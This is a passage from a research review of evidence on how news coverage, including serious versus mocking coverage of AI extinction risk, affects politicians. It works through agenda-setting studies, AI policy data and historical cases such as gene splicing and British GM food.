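Balles and colleagues studied votes on legislation. Like Eisensee and Strömberg, they used unrelated events to measure what happens when attention moves elsewhere. By their account, attention gives voters' wishes more weight against donors' money. This could matter for AI because AI companies and their executives spend heavily on politics, while voters in several countries tell pollsters they want more regulation. Coverage in the week of a vote might therefore influence politicians more than coverage that first alerts them to the danger. However, the study concerns attention to politics in general, not the effect of stories about the bill itself.

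### An experiment with real newsrooms

King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to let them vary coverage on purpose, rather than relying on chance events as Eisensee and Strömberg did. The project took nearly five years to arrange.

For each experiment, the researchers chose one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or education. Between two and five outlets agreed on a subject within it and prepared articles in their usual way. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news, then randomly chose one in which the outlets would publish the articles. In the other week, the outlets published their normal coverage. The researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016 and counted posts on Twitter (now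 X) about the whole policy area, not just the subject of the articles.

Posts rose by 19.4 percent on the first day. Over the week, the articles led to about 13,166 additional posts, equal to 62.7 percent of a normal day's volume or 10.4 percent of a normal week's. The effect had disappeared by the sixth day. The increase came at least partly from more people posting. The balance of opinion in the posts moved 2.3 percentage points toward the views in the articles. Men and women, Democrats and Republicans, and people in different regions reacted similarly.

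This is strong evidence that about three small outlets writing on the same subject can get a country talking about it. Because King, Schneer and White chose the week at random, no outside event could have caused the average difference. They argue that public discussion influences officials, but they did not measure whether any politician said or did anything in response. None of their 11 areas was technology, and they had to avoid breaking news because the articles might have to wait a week. The effect could be larger for a dramatic warning, or smaller for a subject that readers find far-fetched.

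News coverage that gets people to talk about an issue also may not change what they want. In *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, Anand, King and colleagues (2025) worked with Focus Online, a news site that reaches about 45 percent of adult internet users in Germany. They ran four experiments, each with more than 3,000 people, on crime, the economy, the environment and gender equality. Participants read either true or invented news, in either the site's news section or its sponsored section. The version they read had a large effect on their factual beliefs but almost none on their political attitudes or policy preferences, at least in the short term.

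Politicians may therefore often be wrong to presume that coverage changes what the public wants. After reading a sober article about extinction from AI, people might know that prominent scientists are worried and still want the same policies as before, while their representative prepares for an angry public. The result is limited evidence about AI, however, because the experiments compared true stories with false ones and did not test what happens when people read about a danger they had never considered.

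### Storms and what they leave behind

News coverage of an issue is rarely steady. A media storm is a sudden, large and sustained increase in coverage of one issue across many outlets. Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave count an increase as a storm if it lasts at least a week, begins with coverage growing by at least 150 percent from one week to the next, and takes up at least a fifth of front-page stories.

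Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017), in *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, compared American news with congressional hearings from 1996 to 2006. An extra story was associated with a larger increase in hearings during a media storm, when coverage of an issue surges, than at other times. They think this is because politicians ignore most issues until coverage passes a threshold, after which each tries to respond before the others do. If they are right, a hundred articles about extinction in one week would have more influence than the same number spread over a year. Averaging coverage over several years could therefore hide the weeks that had the most effect.

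Media storms and hearings could still have a common cause, because storms usually follow dramatic events, and a dramatic event might lead to hearings even if the press covered it modestly. Walgrave and colleagues had no equivalent of the Olympics to separate the effect of the coverage from the effect of the event. Hearings are also symbolic action, so the study does not contradict the finding that the press has more influence over words than over laws.

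A media storm needs more than a dramatic event to start it. According to UC Davis, *Catching Fire in the News* (2026), by Amber Boydstun, Jill Laufer, Dallas Card and Noah Smith, describes the ingredients of a storm. They include "heat", a dramatic event or discovery, and "fuel", the political and cultural landscape in which it happens. The hacks by AI agents shortly before Jacob Coxon's message may have been fuel. But it is easy to explain a storm this way afterwards, because almost any storm will have had something in the background that looks like fuel.

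In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay about public interest in the environment, the economist Anthony Downs described how attention to a problem usually rises and falls, a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first, a few experts worry about the problem, but the public pays little attention. Then dramatic events alarm people and make them enthusiastic about solving it quickly. Their interest declines as they gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. For a long time afterwards, the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

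Downs thought problems were most likely to follow this path if most people didn't suffer from them every day. Extinction from AI fits that description because it would harm no one until it happened. But AI companies release more capable systems every few months, and each release or accident can alarm people again. Environmental problems in the early 1970s did not change that quickly. The cycle is also hard to disprove, because attention to almost anything rises and falls eventually, and Downs gave no timetable.

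Walgrave and Van Aelst argue that politicians react quickly because a late reaction gets no publicity. A bill that takes two years to pass will come to a vote long after the storm that inspired it. But Downs also noted that agencies and programmes created at the height of interest tend to survive when interest falls, and that a problem which has been through the cycle gets more attention afterwards than one the public never discovered. A short storm could therefore have a lasting effect if somebody already had a plan ready, such as a draft bill or a proposal for a new institute. Researchers would miss this effect if they stopped measuring when the coverage ended.

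### Newspapers and social media

Most of the studies in the 2006 review covered only newspapers and television. Worry about AI developed on blogs and forums, and warnings from researchers who resigned spread as online posts, so established outlets may no longer be the main influence on politicians. *Social Media and Political Agenda Setting*, a study of Swiss newspapers and politicians, noted that the role of social media was still unclear.

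A British immigration scandal shows in the most detail how the two work together. The "Windrush generation" came to Britain from the Caribbean between 1948 and 1973, at the government's invitation. From 2012, stricter rules led officials to treat some of them as illegal immigrants because they lacked documents. Some lost their rights or were deported. Charities and Caribbean diplomats warned the government for years and got no response. Amelia Gentleman of the Guardian began writing regularly about individual cases in November 2017, but for months her articles changed little either.

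In *Political Agenda Setting in the Hybrid Media System*, Langer and Gruber (2020) counted newspaper articles and television reports about the scandal, as well as nearly 1.8 million tweets. They also interviewed several of the people involved.

| Week in 2018 | Articles and TV reports | Front pages and opening TV headlines |
|---|---|---|
| 2–8 April | 1 | 0 |
| 9–15 April | 19 | 2 |
| 16–22 April | 445 | 62 |
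| 23–29 April | 367 | 40 |
| 30 April–6 May | 389 | 37 |
| 7–13 May | 97 | 10 |

The home secretary, Amber Rudd, apologised on 16 April, the day the media storm began, and the prime minister apologised the next day. Rudd resigned on 29 April, after a leak to the Guardian showed that she had misled Parliament. The government later announced a compensation scheme worth up to £600 million.

Social media users took up the story first. By 15 April, a petition to Parliament already had more than 120,000 signatures, mostly from people who had come from Twitter or Facebook. But Google searches, a rough measure of wider public interest, rose sharply only when the established outlets took up the story. Those outlets also kept covering it after interest on Twitter had faded. Langer and Gruber conclude that newspapers and television came late but were crucial, because they made the issue much more visible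 and kept up the pressure.

The timing is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. The storm began on the day that Commonwealth leaders, including those from the Caribbean, started a summit in London and 140 MPs sent the prime minister a letter. Those events gave journalists a reason to cover the scandal, but they also gave the government a reason to apologise even without coverage. Opposition MPs then kept the scandal in the news through questions and committee hearings, so politicians were creating coverage as well as responding to it.

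The Windrush case shows that politicians can know about a problem for a long time before they act. During the debate that followed the petition, the Labour MP Emma Reynolds said that she had known for months and that "other Members have known about it for years". Press coverage made a problem that some MPs already knew about more prominent, as it probably would with the risk of extinction from AI. But Windrush was much easier to turn into policy, because it had victims whom reporters could interview, a single ministry to blame, and remedies that the government could announce within a day.

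Members of Congress seem to pay more attention to their own supporters than to the public as a whole. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) compared about 650,000 tweets that members sent in 2013 and 2014 with tweets from each party's supporters, people who followed the news, a random sample of users and 36 large media outlets. The researchers used software to sort the tweets into topics and identified 46 political issues among them. They then tested whether a rise in one group's attention to an issue predicted a rise in another's over the following days.

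When Republican supporters increased their attention to an issue by 10 percentage points for a day, both parties in Congress increased theirs by a total of about 3 points over the next 15 days. The same increase by members of Congress predicted a rise of only 0.75 to 1.25 points among Republican supporters. Politicians followed the general public much less than they followed party supporters. They also often followed media outlets, which tended to cover the issues that interested party supporters.

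Barberá and colleagues used Twitter to measure attention and did not test whether tweets influence politicians more than newspapers do. They call their results descriptive, because an event they didn't measure could have drawn supporters' attention first and politicians' a few days later. A member of Congress can also tweet about an issue without doing anything else. Still, their results suggest why sober coverage of extinction might have had little effect for so long. Stories about immigration or health care reach supporters who already care and will press their party to respond. Extinction was not yet either party's issue, so an article about it probably had no such supporters to pass it on.

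## Statistical and experimental tests on AI policy

Studies of disasters and scandals can only suggest how politicians might react to news about AI, and few researchers have tested this reaction directly. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) came closest by comparing how much attention the public, Congress and the New York Times paid to AI each week from 2017 to 2019.

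### Congress and the New York Times

Schiff collected 4,895,518 tweets from the public with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles containing the phrase "artificial intelligence". AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. Members posted about 1.1 million tweets over the three years, so roughly one in 750 was about AI, and about half the members never mentioned it. Schiff mainly wanted to know whether the public influences Congress, and included the Times as a rough guide to the national mood.

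If interest in AI was growing everywhere, the three groups would seem linked even if they ignored one another. Schiff's main method, ARIMA modelling, deals with this mostly by comparing week-to-week changes instead of totals. It also accounts for the fact that one busy week often leads to another, which leaves only the unexpected rises and falls. Schiff then checked whether unexpected rises in Times coverage came in the same weeks as unexpected rises in congressional tweets.

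The other method, vector autoregression (VAR), accounts for the order in which the groups' attention changed. Schiff predicted each group's attention in a given week from all three groups' attention in the previous two weeks. If including earlier Times coverage gives a better prediction for Congress than using only earlier tweets by Congress and the public, then changes in Times coverage came before changes in Congress's attention.

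The main result comes from the same-week method. In weeks when Times coverage was one standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) higher, Congress as a whole posted 0.87 more tweets about AI, an increase of 13.1 percent on a base of 6.66. The p-value was 0.024, so if there were no real link, a result at least this large would occur by chance about 2.4 percent of the time.

| Same-week link | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
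|---|---|---|---|---|
| More Times coverage, change in Congress's tweets | +13.1%* | +18.0%* | +13.6% | +3.7% |
| More public tweets, change in Congress's tweets | +22.4%* | +20.2%* | +13.1% | +3.7% |
| More tweets by Congress, change in Times coverage | +8.5%* | +9.0%* | +6.1% | +1.2% |

*Statistically significant at the 5 percent level.*

The last three columns show the frames that Schiff looked for. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth, the ethics frame covers social harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and the competition frame is mostly about rivalry with China.

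A same-week comparison cannot show whether the Times influences Congress more than Congress influences the Times, even though 13.1 percent is more than 8.5 percent. The two figures describe nearly the same correlation in opposite directions, and they differ mostly because some counts vary more than others. A group that posts about seven tweets a week can easily double its output, while a newspaper's coverage is steadier. In the clearest example, more tweeting by Congress went with only 2.4 percent more tweeting by the public, compared with 22.4 percent in the other direction, yet the p-values were almost identical (0.002 and 0.003).

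The lagged method is therefore the better test of who leads. It estimated that Times coverage had a positive effect on Congress, but the 95 percent confidence interval included zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. Earlier public tweets explained about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and earlier Times coverage explained 4 to 5 percent. When Schiff left out same-week coverage and used only coverage from one, two or three weeks before, the effects shrank and were not significant.

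News coverage could still influence politicians within days. The Belgian newsrooms that Vliegenthart and Walgrave studied mostly copied one another within a day, and the effect of the articles that King, Schneer and White arranged had disappeared by the sixth day. A member of Congress who reads an article on Tuesday and tweets about it on Wednesday would appear only in the same-week result. So would a member who gives a speech on Tuesday that the Times reports on Wednesday. Members tweeted about AI too rarely for Schiff to separate the two cases with daily figures.

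### What the Times result can support

Outside events could also explain the result, since a product launch, a White House order or a public letter can reach newsrooms and congressional offices at the same time. Schiff acknowledges that the models leave out such events and says that the links can't safely be read as causal. He argues that few outside influences apart from the media and the public would bring AI to politicians' attention. That is doubtful, because many companies, campaigners and officials contact politicians directly.

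German evidence suggests that politicians can also prompt the coverage. *Power dynamics in AI discourse* (2025), a dissertation on Germany between 2012 and 2021, compared traditional media, policy documents and the Twitter accounts of journalists and politicians. It describes a shift in media coverage as politicians began to write AI policies. Coverage went through a cycle of hype between 2018 and 2020 and turned towards economics and politics. This resembles the French surge of 2018, when President Macron announced a national strategy, and is what indexing would predict.

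The Times result is also weak evidence about whether serious coverage matters. Congressional tweets about ethics rose by 13.6 percent in weeks with more ethics coverage, about the same increase as for tweets about AI in general, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). There were only 413 ethics tweets in three years, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, and its result doesn't show that Congress ignored coverage of AI's dangers.

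The larger difficulty is how Schiff identified ethics coverage. Schiff used a list of keywords for each frame, and a single keyword was enough to place a message under that frame. The ethics list included "bias" and "privacy", but also "trust", "safe", "threat" and "humanity". Because newspaper articles are long, each list matched most of the Times articles, with 68 percent counted as ethics, 69 percent as competition and 90 percent as innovation. Schiff tested each keyword on samples of tweets and Times articles, and kept it only if at least 75 percent of its uses fitted the frame. The finished lists also matched Schiff's hand-sorting of 2,000 tweets well, but that check did not include Times articles.

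An article joking about killer robots that threaten humanity would therefore count as an article about ethics, and so would a careful report on biased hiring software. None of the lists contained the word "extinction". Schiff mentions that a 2017 Department of Homeland Security paper had treated "threat to humanity" as a separate frame, so such articles could already be counted at the time.

The Times collection may also include many articles that are hardly about AI, because Schiff kept every article that contained the phrase. Bruinsma and colleagues discarded most of their Swedish opinion pieces because the pieces mentioned AI only in passing.

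Tweets are symbolic action, and some evidence suggests that concern about AI's harms led to little concrete policy in those years. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 documents on AI strategy that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. Ethics featured heavily in the documents' broad statements of purpose but often did not lead to specific policies. When it did, officials tended to justify those policies by economic goals, for instance by arguing that people would buy more AI products if they trusted them.

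Schiff suggests that privacy did better than inequality partly because officials believed technical fixes could solve it. If so, officials would be less likely to budget for a danger without an agreed remedy, such as extinction, even if they named it in a statement of purpose. But the documents show only what officials wrote, and Schiff did not compare them with news coverage.

All of this happened before ChatGPT, when most voters had never used a chatbot and no group of AI company leaders had signed a warning about human extinction. A small same-week link between a newspaper's coverage and a few tweets in 2018 is weak evidence of how politicians reacted to much heavier coverage five years later.

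### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Random assignment can rule out common causes, and Sevenans and Helfer used it with politicians who agreed to take a survey. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, measured the behavior of politicians' offices that didn't know they were in an experiment. Schiff and Schiff registered their plan in advance and worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators.

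In late 2021, each office received one of six emails at random, according to Schiff and Schiff's account of the experiment. Some told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethical and social effects. One of the ethical stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. All the emails invited the office to an online seminar on AI for state legislators that December.

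Offices counted as engaged if they clicked on a link to the story, the fact sheet or other material, clicked to register for the seminar, or attended it. Offices that received a story engaged 34 percent more than the control group, and offices that received expert information engaged 28 percent more. These are relative increases. If 10 percent of the control offices had engaged, for example, a 34 percent increase would mean a rate of 13.4 percent.

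Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories work as well as expert information, even on a technical subject. They found that emails that framed AI in ethical terms did as well as those that framed it in economic terms, regardless of party.

The study of Congress found only a weak result for ethics, but it measured tweets, while this study measured clicks on a link. Clicking is quick and private, so legislators may have been willing to read about the harms of AI before they were willing to commit themselves publicly by tweeting about them. The results could also differ because there were few congressional tweets about ethics, or because state and federal politics differ.

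Legislators in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which supports Walgrave and Van Aelst's expectation that outside information matters most when an issue is new. Legislators in states with better-staffed legislatures also engaged more, so the offices most in need of help were not always the most likely to use it.

The experiment gives good evidence that the content of a message can change what a legislator's office looks at. It does not show that news coverage has the same effect, because the messages were emails from a think tank and came with an invitation. An article might have had a larger effect, since politicians in Sevenans's experiment said they were more likely to read the same information in a newspaper than in an email. It might also have had a smaller one, because an email goes directly to the office and includes a request for a response, while an article competes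 with everything else in the paper.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how politicians would respond to emails about extinction, which has no victim like Robert Williams and no remedy as simple as a rule on facial recognition. All the emails were serious in tone, so the experiment could not show whether ridicule would have kept anyone from clicking.

### Data from after ChatGPT

In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore's parliament and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, mostly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Defence was prominent in the US debates, while economic innovation and workers' skills were prominent in Singapore's.

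But politicians can talk more about AI without changing how they see it. According to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the narratives about AI in them hardly changed, even after ChatGPT. Members kept presenting AI as something governments could control through coordinated rules. A count of speeches would have shown a large change after ChatGPT, even though the parliament's basic account of AI stayed the same.

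AI also remains a small part of what parliaments discuss. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 33 parliaments, reports that AI made up 1.06 percent of substantive speech in 2023 and 1.70 percent in 2026. The share of this AI speech that concerned work grew from 18.0 to 33.8 percent, so much of the growth was about jobs and skills, which voters can already see changing. Speech about other aspects of AI, which would include most of any debate about extinction, also grew, from about 0.87 to 1.13 percent of all substantive speech.

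These studies show when politicians' attention changed but not why. ChatGPT's release strongly affected both news coverage and politicians' attention. Politicians could try it themselves, hear about it from their children and read about it in the newspaper in the same week. To separate these influences, researchers would need to measure news coverage alongside the speeches. No published study appears to have extended Schiff's analysis of 2017 to 2019 to the years since ChatGPT's release. Cheung has studied the British debate of 2023, and others have run survey experiments on the public. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a paper for an American conference in April 2026, examines presidential speeches and congressional records, but these again come only from politicians.

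The Swedish opinion pieces at least allow a comparison between politicians and other writers. Bruinsma and colleagues classed 11 of the 74 pieces as mainly about long-term or existential risk. No politician wrote any of the 11. Academics wrote eight, and people from industry wrote the other three, alone or with academics. One mathematician wrote four of the 11, and no computer scientist wrote on the subject.

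Swedish opinion pages had given existential risk some sober coverage by October 2023, but no politician had joined the discussion there. This is slight evidence against the idea that respectable coverage is enough to make politicians concerned. But 11 pieces is a very small sample, the study ended within a year of ChatGPT's release, and politicians may have reacted somewhere other than the opinion pages.

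A survey can measure concern that politicians never express in public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and townships in April and May 2022, and of 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so a change in officials' answers could reflect ChatGPT itself, news coverage of it, or both.

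Researchers could narrow this down by comparing officials who answered the later survey shortly before and shortly after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement made headlines at the end of May 2023. ChatGPT was equally available to both groups, and few local officials would have learned of the statement except through the news. But people who answer a survey early may differ from those who answer late, and the comparison could not separate the effect of the statement itself from that of respectful reporting about it.

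Researchers have also collected records of what politicians have done. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a team's study of 181 state bills on AI and how individual legislators voted on them. The data end in 2022, and Parinandi called the study already dated. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They wanted to know how party conflict develops around a new issue, not what the press contributed. Combining such records with data on local news coverage would let researchers test whether coverage affects laws as well as speeches.

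### How to isolate seriousness

Researchers could use Helfer's method to vary the tone of an invented news report, but this would show only how politicians think they would react. The email method that Schiff and Schiff used could measure politicians' actual behavior.

Researchers could email every state legislator's office the same warning of extinction from AI. A third of the offices would also get a link to a sober article about the warning, a third a link to a mocking one, and a third no article. The two articles would need the same facts, length and publication, because otherwise the experiment might only measure the newspaper's reputation, as Helfer's logos did. The email would then ask the legislator to read a short briefing in private and to sign a public statement.

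If fear of ridicule keeps politicians silent, the mocking article should reduce signatures much more than it reduces reading. Comparing these offices with those that got no article would also show whether coverage in any tone is better than none.

With about 2,430 offices in each group, the experiment could usually detect a fall in signatures from 5 percent to 3.3 percent. The main obstacle is ethical. A newspaper is unlikely to publish a mocking version of a story for an experiment, and researchers who wrote one themselves would be sending fake news to real legislators. They would have to tell the offices afterwards that the story was fake, and some offices would be angry.

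Researchers could avoid the deception by using changes in coverage that happen anyway. Eisensee and Strömberg's method would help measure the effect of the amount of coverage, since a warning about AI gets less space on a busy news day. It would not help measure the effect of tone, because other news reduces the number of stories about the warning without making them more or less respectful.

A change of reporter might help show whether news coverage affects politicians' concern about AI risk. Suppose a regional newspaper's technology correspondent, who always made fun of the idea that AI could cause human extinction, leaves for another job and a more sober reporter takes over. Researchers could compare what legislators in that region said and how they voted before and after the change, and do the same for regions where the correspondent stayed. They would have to check that the editor had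 not picked the new reporter because local politicians were already becoming worried. They would also need many such changes, since other events could have influenced legislators around the time of any single one.

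## Earlier risks that the press mocked or took up

Nobody has yet run an experiment comparing serious with mocking coverage of AI, but journalists and politicians have dealt with other dangers that sounded like fiction, including gene splicing in the 1970s, genetically modified (GM) food in Britain in the late 1990s, self-replicating nanotechnology, and asteroid impacts. If the belief about AI holds for other risks, respectful coverage should have come before political action in these cases, without a common cause behind both. Asteroids are a useful check on the other three because they are a natural danger that no industry promotes or defends.

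### Gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s, often using *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how worry about the work began among the researchers themselves. In 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about Berg's plan to splice bacterial genes into a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Berg postponed putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*.

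In July 1974 a committee led by Berg held a press conference and asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, to write safety guidelines.

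About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. The organisers invited 16 journalists, including reporters from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and Rolling Stone, who agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during most of the controversy, calls their commentary "generally laudatory, respectful". On the day of the closing press conference, a new NIH committee adopted the scientists' statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

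The NIH committee can't have been reacting to press accounts of Asilomar, because reporters had only just become free to publish them. Coverage of the 1974 warning may have helped prompt the rules, but Berg's group had also made its request to the NIH directly. The same expert warning seems to have produced both the respectful stories and the rules.

Journalists used science fiction imagery even in respectful coverage. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate, quotes a 1975 New York Times report that connected the research with creating "armies of obedient slaves". Time titled its piece *Doomsday*. Reporters still treated the danger as real, probably because the people who had raised it were eminent biologists who were delaying their own work.

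Some politicians reacted to the scientists' behaviour as much as to the danger. Senator Edward Kennedy thought the people at Asilomar were making public policy and "making it in private", according to *Germ Line Gene Editing*. In late 1975 Kennedy and two Republican senators proposed a bill to create a commission to study scientific breakthroughs, but it did not pass the Senate that year.

#### One article on a mayor's desk

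The best evidence that a news story led to action comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a case Scheffler (2025) reconstructs in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. Harvard planned a laboratory there with the second-highest of four levels of containment. In February 1976 it used a classified advertisement in a local newspaper to announce a public meeting about the building. The advertisement didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. On 8 June the Boston Phoenix, an alternative weekly, ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard". One of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed the story, and it ended up on his desk.

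The city council held its first hearing 15 days later. That summer it halted the research for three months, then extended the halt by another three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. It also appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers and doctors, to judge the danger. The board reported in January 1977, and in February the council let the work resume under rules that Time described as only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

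Vellucci had personal and political reasons to react. He had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve the city's parking problem. His supporters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long complained that others decided where to put factories without considering their health. Vellucci suspected that his father had died of a disease caught at work. The article described a local danger involving a familiar opponent, and he could act on it because the city could forbid anything that threatened public health. An article about the risk to humanity in general would have been less useful to a mayor.

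The story might have reached the council anyway. Before the Phoenix published it, scientists who opposed the laboratory had invited a council member, Barbara Ackermann, to watch Harvard's internal review. The newspaper and the council were therefore both learning about the laboratory through the same dispute among biologists. The article probably made the reaction faster and louder, but nobody can say whether there would have been one without it.

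The reaction was not especially sober either. Vellucci warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". The first hearing began with high school students singing "This Land Is Your Land", and a former Harvard professor who attended remembered a city official dressed as the American flag. The council still passed binding rules, so in this case a politician could treat the subject theatrically, apparently with little fear of ridicule, and turn it into policy.

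#### Twelve bills and no law

By 1977 a federal law on recombinant DNA research seemed likely. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, written by critics of the research, noted that molecular biology had reached local front pages for the first time and that a government task force had recommended legislation. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some federal law would eventually control the research. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, but none became law, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

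One reason is that some of the scientists who had first raised the alarm became convinced that the work was safe. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* that this happened just as the legislation was moving forward. These scientists lobbied against the strictest provisions, particularly those in a bill by Kennedy. In October 1977, The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* credited a campaign aimed at the press and Congress with getting Kennedy to back down.

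*The Recombinant DNA Act*, Zimmerman's paper for a House subcommittee, gives a more mundane explanation. It says the subcommittees, the White House and the NIH all agreed that the NIH guidelines were sound and should apply to everyone, including private companies, but the bills stalled because members added so many amendments about procedure. Universities also wanted federal rules to override local ones like those in Cambridge, while environmental groups wanted towns to be free to set stricter ones. Zimmerman had a reason to blame complexity, because he was promoting a simpler two-year bill, which also failed.

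Both explanations count against expecting press attention to produce a law. Politicians couldn't pass one despite heavy coverage, a respected warning and an agreed safety standard. The existing guidelines may have made a law seem less urgent. But most of what governments did happened outside Congress. The NIH rules changed how laboratories worked across the country, and by Scheffler's count, 90 communities in the Boston area had their own regulations by 2024.

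### GM food in Britain

British coverage of biotechnology was mostly positive until 1996, and shoppers bought tomato paste made from GM tomatoes with little objection. Two events that year changed this. In March, the health secretary told Parliament that people had probably caught a new and fatal brain disease from beef infected with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Officials had spent years reassuring the public that beef was safe. In the autumn, American soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans began to arrive, so people could no longer easily tell whether they were eating GM food.

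In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, said in a television documentary that GM potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the work, and the institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the Guardian published a letter from 22 scientists supporting Pusztai. GM food then led the news for more than a week.

Durant and Lindsey (2000), in *The ‘Great GM Food Debate’*, studied this media storm for the British Parliament, using coverage from 11 national newspapers and several BBC programmes between 8 January and 8 June 1999. They found that whether a newspaper was campaigning mattered more than whether it was a popular tabloid or a serious broadsheet. The campaigners included two broadsheets, the Guardian and the Independent on Sunday. When Tony Blair, the prime minister, said he was happy to eat GM food, the Daily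 Mirror called him "The Prime Monster", while the Daily Telegraph ran the headline "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods".

Science reporters had covered most earlier biotechnology news, but they wrote none of the news articles on the two days when the GM story broke.

| Who wrote the news articles | Before February | 11–12 February | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political journalists | 41% | 45% | 32% |
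| Environment journalists | 18% | 9% | 17% |
| General news reporters | 0% | 18% | 14% |
| Science and technology journalists | 5% | 0% | 10% |

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science in the Media* notes that a House of Lords committee considered this one of the main problems with the coverage. Politicians, though, find it harder to leave a political correspondent's story to somebody else, because it is about what they will do. Indexing would also predict the shift once the parties begin to disagree.

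#### Who led whom

The order of events in early February fits poorly with the idea that newspapers moved politicians. William Hague, the leader of the opposition, was calling for a halt to GM food by 4 February, before the Daily Mail openly launched its campaign on 6 February and the Independent on Sunday followed on 7 February. Durant and Lindsey think that the opposition emboldened the newspapers by breaking with a long-standing agreement between the parties.

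But the Mail and the Express, which were competing for readers, had been running undeclared campaigns for some time before that. Before February, about a third of the articles in campaigning newspapers were commentary, compared with none in the others. Hague may have seen those articles as evidence that voters would welcome a fight. Politicians and newspapers seem to have encouraged each other, and both were responding to public distrust that dated from the BSE crisis. A quarter of the articles on GM food in January mentioned BSE or a related term. Durant and Lindsey say that the scientists' letter "occasioned" the storm rather than causing it, and that another trigger might have done the same.

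The storm depended on campaigners as well as journalists, since an environmental organisation had arranged the letter and given it to a sympathetic newspaper. Durant and Lindsey note that when the Sunday Times campaigned against the accepted scientific view of the cause of AIDS, no wider movement followed. They doubt that newspapers would have campaigned against GM food if government policy had not already moved far from public opinion.

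#### From defence to delay

The government first defended the technology and complained about the press. Blair rejected a moratorium and wrote in the Daily Telegraph of "two weeks of misinformation". Officials also tried to manage the story. Farmers Weekly's *Politicians chew the fat over GM food* (1999) described a leaked Cabinet Office questionnaire that asked other departments 40 questions about how to handle enquiries on the subject. In May, Farmers Weekly's *Government plot to push GM food* (1999) summarised newspaper reports of a Biotechnology Presentation Group, which ministers had allegedly set up to counter criticism in the media. This is an example of presumed influence, because ministers disagreed with the coverage but would not have tried to counter it if they had thought it had no effect on voters.

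The government made several concessions. During the storm, it announced that it would review the membership and duties of its advisory committee on releasing GM organisms. In November 1999 ministers and the industry agreed that farmers would not grow GM crops commercially until large field trials had finished. In February 2000 Blair accepted in the Independent on Sunday, one of the campaigning newspapers, that GM food could do harm. Durant and Lindsey found that the government had reformed the whole system of regulation and tightened many parts of it. But it had started a general review of that system before the storm, so some of the reform might have happened anyway.

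The European Union (EU) became stricter on GM crops without prompting from British headlines. It stopped approving new ones in October 1998, four months before the storm in the British press. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Denmark, declared they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The block lasted until 2004. Continental voters had also lived through the BSE crisis and received the same unlabelled soya, which suggests that those events explain much of the British reaction too.

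Of the four cases, GM food is still the best evidence that the press can push a reluctant national government into substantial action, but it offers little evidence that *sober* coverage does so. The newspapers that led the attack printed "Frankenstein" headlines, and those that reported most carefully mostly followed their lead. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed Pusztai's study and found in June 1999 that it was badly flawed, but by then the political argument no longer depended on it.

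### Grey goo

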